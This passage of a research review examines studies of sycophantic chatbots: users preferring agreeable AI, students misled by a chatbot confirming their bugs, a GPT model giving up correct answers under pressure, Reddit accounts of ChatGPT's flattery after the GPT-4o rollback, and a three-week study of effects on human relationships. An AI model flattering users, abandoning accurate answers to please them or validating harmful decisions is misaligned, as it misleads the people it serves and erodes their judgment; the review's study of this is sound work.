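Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. People preferred chatbots that agreed with them over ones that disagreed, and regarded the agreeable ones as unbiased. Talking to the agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain. The researchers concluded that people show a "preference for and blindness to sycophantic AI" (quoted in PsyPost,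 *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*).

Someone who calls an adviser unbiased is unlikely to suspect an ulterior motive. But their failure to notice bias may have little to do with the adviser being an AI. People who think their own politics are reasonable will probably also find a like-minded colleague fair. Without a comparison to a human partner who gave the same one-sided arguments, we can't tell whether people are slower to see bias in a machine.

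In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students who were new to machine learning to repair two faulty programs, each with the help of a different chatbot. One chatbot confirmed the students' mistaken ideas about what was wrong, and the other corrected them. With the agreeing chatbot, students did significantly worse at the task and relied on unhelpful advice in about 47% of their exchanges, compared with 3% with the correcting one. Yet they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference.

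With only 24 people, the true share behind that figure could be anywhere from about half to 85%, and the study was too small to detect slight differences in the ratings. Bo and colleagues also varied agreement rather than praise, and tried to keep the chatbots' tone similar. In their illustration, even the correcting chatbot begins with "Great idea". The students could have spotted the agreeing chatbot only if they knew their own ideas were wrong, and Bo and colleagues had recruited novices because novices were likely to be mistaken. The bakery owner is in a similar position if she can't judge a business plan, but she can still see that "brilliant" is a strong word.

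Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, varied how much a chatbot flattered by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini one of three sets of instructions or leaving it in its default state. An "objective" version put accuracy first and disagreed politely when warranted. A mildly sycophantic version gave support before any criticism, and a strongly sycophantic one put agreement ahead of accuracy. In a test where a simulated user kept pressing for wrong answers to factual questions, the objective version finished with 81.9% correct answers, the default version with 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7%.

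Two hundred people each discussed three topics, such as a four-day working week, with one of these versions. On five-point scales, they rated the objective version 0.7 to 0.8 points less respectful and about half a point less satisfying than the other three. They also trusted it 0.52 points less than the default version (95% interval 0.25 to 0.78). Neither sycophantic version differed significantly from the default in respect, satisfaction or trust.

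Naveed and Fain call this an accuracy-approval gap, but their participants never chose between an accurate chatbot and a pleasant one. The factual test was separate from the discussions, and a discussion question such as whether a four-day week should be standard has no correct answer. Participants therefore could not see that the strongly sycophantic version would give up a correct answer under pressure. The instructions changed tone and disagreement together, so participants may have disliked the objective version for either or both.

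The default version was already very agreeable. On three sets of two-choice questions, it gave the answer that matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. Making it more agreeable did not detectably improve people's opinion of it, but it did not make them suspicious either.

Yu and Rau's readers, by contrast, trusted the most flattering replies less. Point of view may explain part of the difference, because Naveed and Fain's participants were praised for opinions they actually held. It may also matter that Yu and Rau's participants saw a series of replies and could notice that some were much more effusive than others, while Naveed and Fain's used one version throughout.

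None of these studies had targets and observers rate the same conversation. Researchers could show each target's conversation to a stranger and ask both people the same questions. They would need to tell both clearly whether the speaker was a person or an AI. If observers were harsher than targets by the same amount for both sources, the difference would come from being flattered. If the gap were smaller for the AI, observers might be relying partly on motives that they see only in people.

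Current results don't allow even a rough comparison between observers and targets of flattery. Rehani and colleagues report how trust correlated with perceived sycophancy, while Naveed and Fain report average trust in each version of the chatbot. Observers could trust a chatbot less when it seems obsequious, and targets could trust an agreeable chatbot more than a frank one, even if both groups respond to flattery in the same way.

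### What users say about a chatbot's motives

Users' own accounts show which motives for flattery people suggest unprompted, while questionnaires show only whether they accept a motive worded by a researcher. OpenAI's withdrawal of its GPT-4o update in April 2025 gave users a reason to think about why a chatbot flatters. Bo and colleagues recount OpenAI's explanation that the flattery was an unintended effect of a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, that had weakened the main signal keeping sycophancy in check.

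For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT. All date from July to December 2025, months after the withdrawal, so they reflect later opinions rather than first reactions.

Many of these users argued that OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose to keep people engaged, attract subscribers and avoid liability. One compared this to how social networks hold people's attention even when this harms them. Another pointed to instructions OpenAI had reportedly given GPT-4o to match the user's "vibe" and tone.

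Other explanations did not involve a motive. Some users described flattery as a by-product of training on human ratings, much as researchers do, though Noshin and colleagues estimate that only about 0.05% of the discussion mentioned this kind of training. A few blamed users, saying that the chatbot mirrors what they type or that people in general prefer agreement to facts. Noshin and colleagues don't report how many blamed the company, so we can't say how common that suspicion was, even on this forum.

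Users also described the chatbot in words that normally apply to people. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, report that one user called ChatGPT "manipulative" and another said it kept "gaslighting" them, which means making someone doubt their own memory or judgement. A third wrote that it invites vulnerable people to believe it has feelings for them. "Manipulative" seems to imply that the program has a plan, but the word could equally describe the effect of its replies or the intentions of its makers. A start-up founder called it a "yes man" Golem after it had approved all of their ideas. The phrase combines a person who usually agrees in the hope of benefiting with a clay figure from Jewish legend that obeys its maker.

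The founder had tested ChatGPT by proposing deliberately bad ideas. Other users pretended to be someone else, asked the same question in a different tone, or compared the answer with another chatbot's. With any of these methods, users can check whether approval depends on merit without making assumptions about motive. The bakery owner could describe a plan she knows would fail and see whether the chatbot calls that brilliant too.

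ChatGPT had convinced one user that a project would succeed. When people began to say that the company had designed the flattery, the user believed them, lost confidence, gave up the project and no longer knew what was real. The user seems to have ended up less confident than before ChatGPT's praise, or at least less willing to continue. The user also felt foolish for trusting the chatbot and said so, which suggests that people who are flattered may also blame themselves.

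Some users defended the flattery or regretted losing it. One who said they worked in mental health praised GPT-4o for recognising how much courage it takes to seek help. Another, who had called ChatGPT "mom", grieved when an update ended its compliments. These people may have seen no ulterior motive, or may not have cared because they valued the support.

Such posts are useful for finding out what explanations people have, but they can't show how common each one is:

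- **Selection.** Noshin and colleagues searched for 73 terms related to sycophancy. Someone who never noticed the flattery, like most of Bo and colleagues' students, had no reason to write about it.
- **Counting.** They estimated that 9.46% of the discussion was negative about sycophancy and 9.96% positive, using lists of emotional words. A sarcastic "beautiful" could count as praise.
- **Wording.** They paraphrased every quotation to protect users' privacy, so a word such as "manipulative" may be theirs rather than the user's.
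- **Accuracy.** One user remembered the April 2025 version of GPT-4o as objective and blamed later versions for flattery, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's withdrawal of an April update for flattering too much.

Noshin and Sultana used the same collection of posts, so their article does not independently confirm the other one. Neither article compares ChatGPT with human flatterers. People may also think of the company more readily on a forum about its product than while talking with the chatbot.

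### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

A flattering chatbot can also change what people expect from other people. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, ran five studies with 3,075 people who wanted advice on personal matters. They compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o mainly with one that neither agreed nor disagreed. This isolates the effect of approval better than a comparison with a critical chatbot.

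In one study, 228 people described a personal situation and rated how important different kinds of support would be from either an AI or someone close to them. They rated understanding, care and recognition of their strengths as much more important when they came from someone close. In another study, 391 people discussed their situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. The sycophantic one gave them more of these kinds of support, by 0.54 standard deviations for emotional support and 0.73 for recognition, but they found its practical advice no more informative.

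In a third study, participants who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected that it would take slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (0.18 standard deviations). They were also more inclined to feel they had already discussed the matter enough (0.26). The bakery owner might therefore be less likely to show her plan to a friend who would tell her to wait a year.

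In the longest study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. The situations they discussed mostly involved doubtful decisions, such as ending a friendship, so that unconditional approval could do harm.

Participants felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot as the weeks went on. They also found its conversations more helpful than those of the neutral chatbot and were more inclined to act on its advice. When asked at the end, they rated it high on validation and low on challenge, so they could recognise that it mostly validated them and still value what it told them. Ibrahim and colleagues did not ask participants whether the validation seemed excessive or why they thought the chatbot gave it.

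Participants who had used the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their interactions with other people, rating them 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 after the neutral chatbot. The difference is small (0.20 standard deviations), and Ibrahim and colleagues had planned to treat this measure as exploratory. Participants spent no less time with others. Their satisfaction seems to have fallen because the chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as other people did. With the neutral chatbot, participants felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI, but with the sycophantic one the gap was only 0.13 points.

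In the last study, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was the most popular, chosen by 54.6%. Those who chose it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, while those who chose the challenging version were more likely to mention objective advice. People who can compare the styles directly may therefore still choose the sycophantic one, and for reasons unrelated to whether it is right.

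Ibrahim and colleagues measured satisfaction with human company, not reactions to human flattery. A person used to constant approval from a chatbot might find an employee's compliments weak, or might value them more because the employee made some effort to give them. Two people could rate the same employee differently because one of them has spent three weeks with a chatbot that always took her side. Experiments that compare human and AI flatterers should therefore record how often participants already turn to chatbots for advice.
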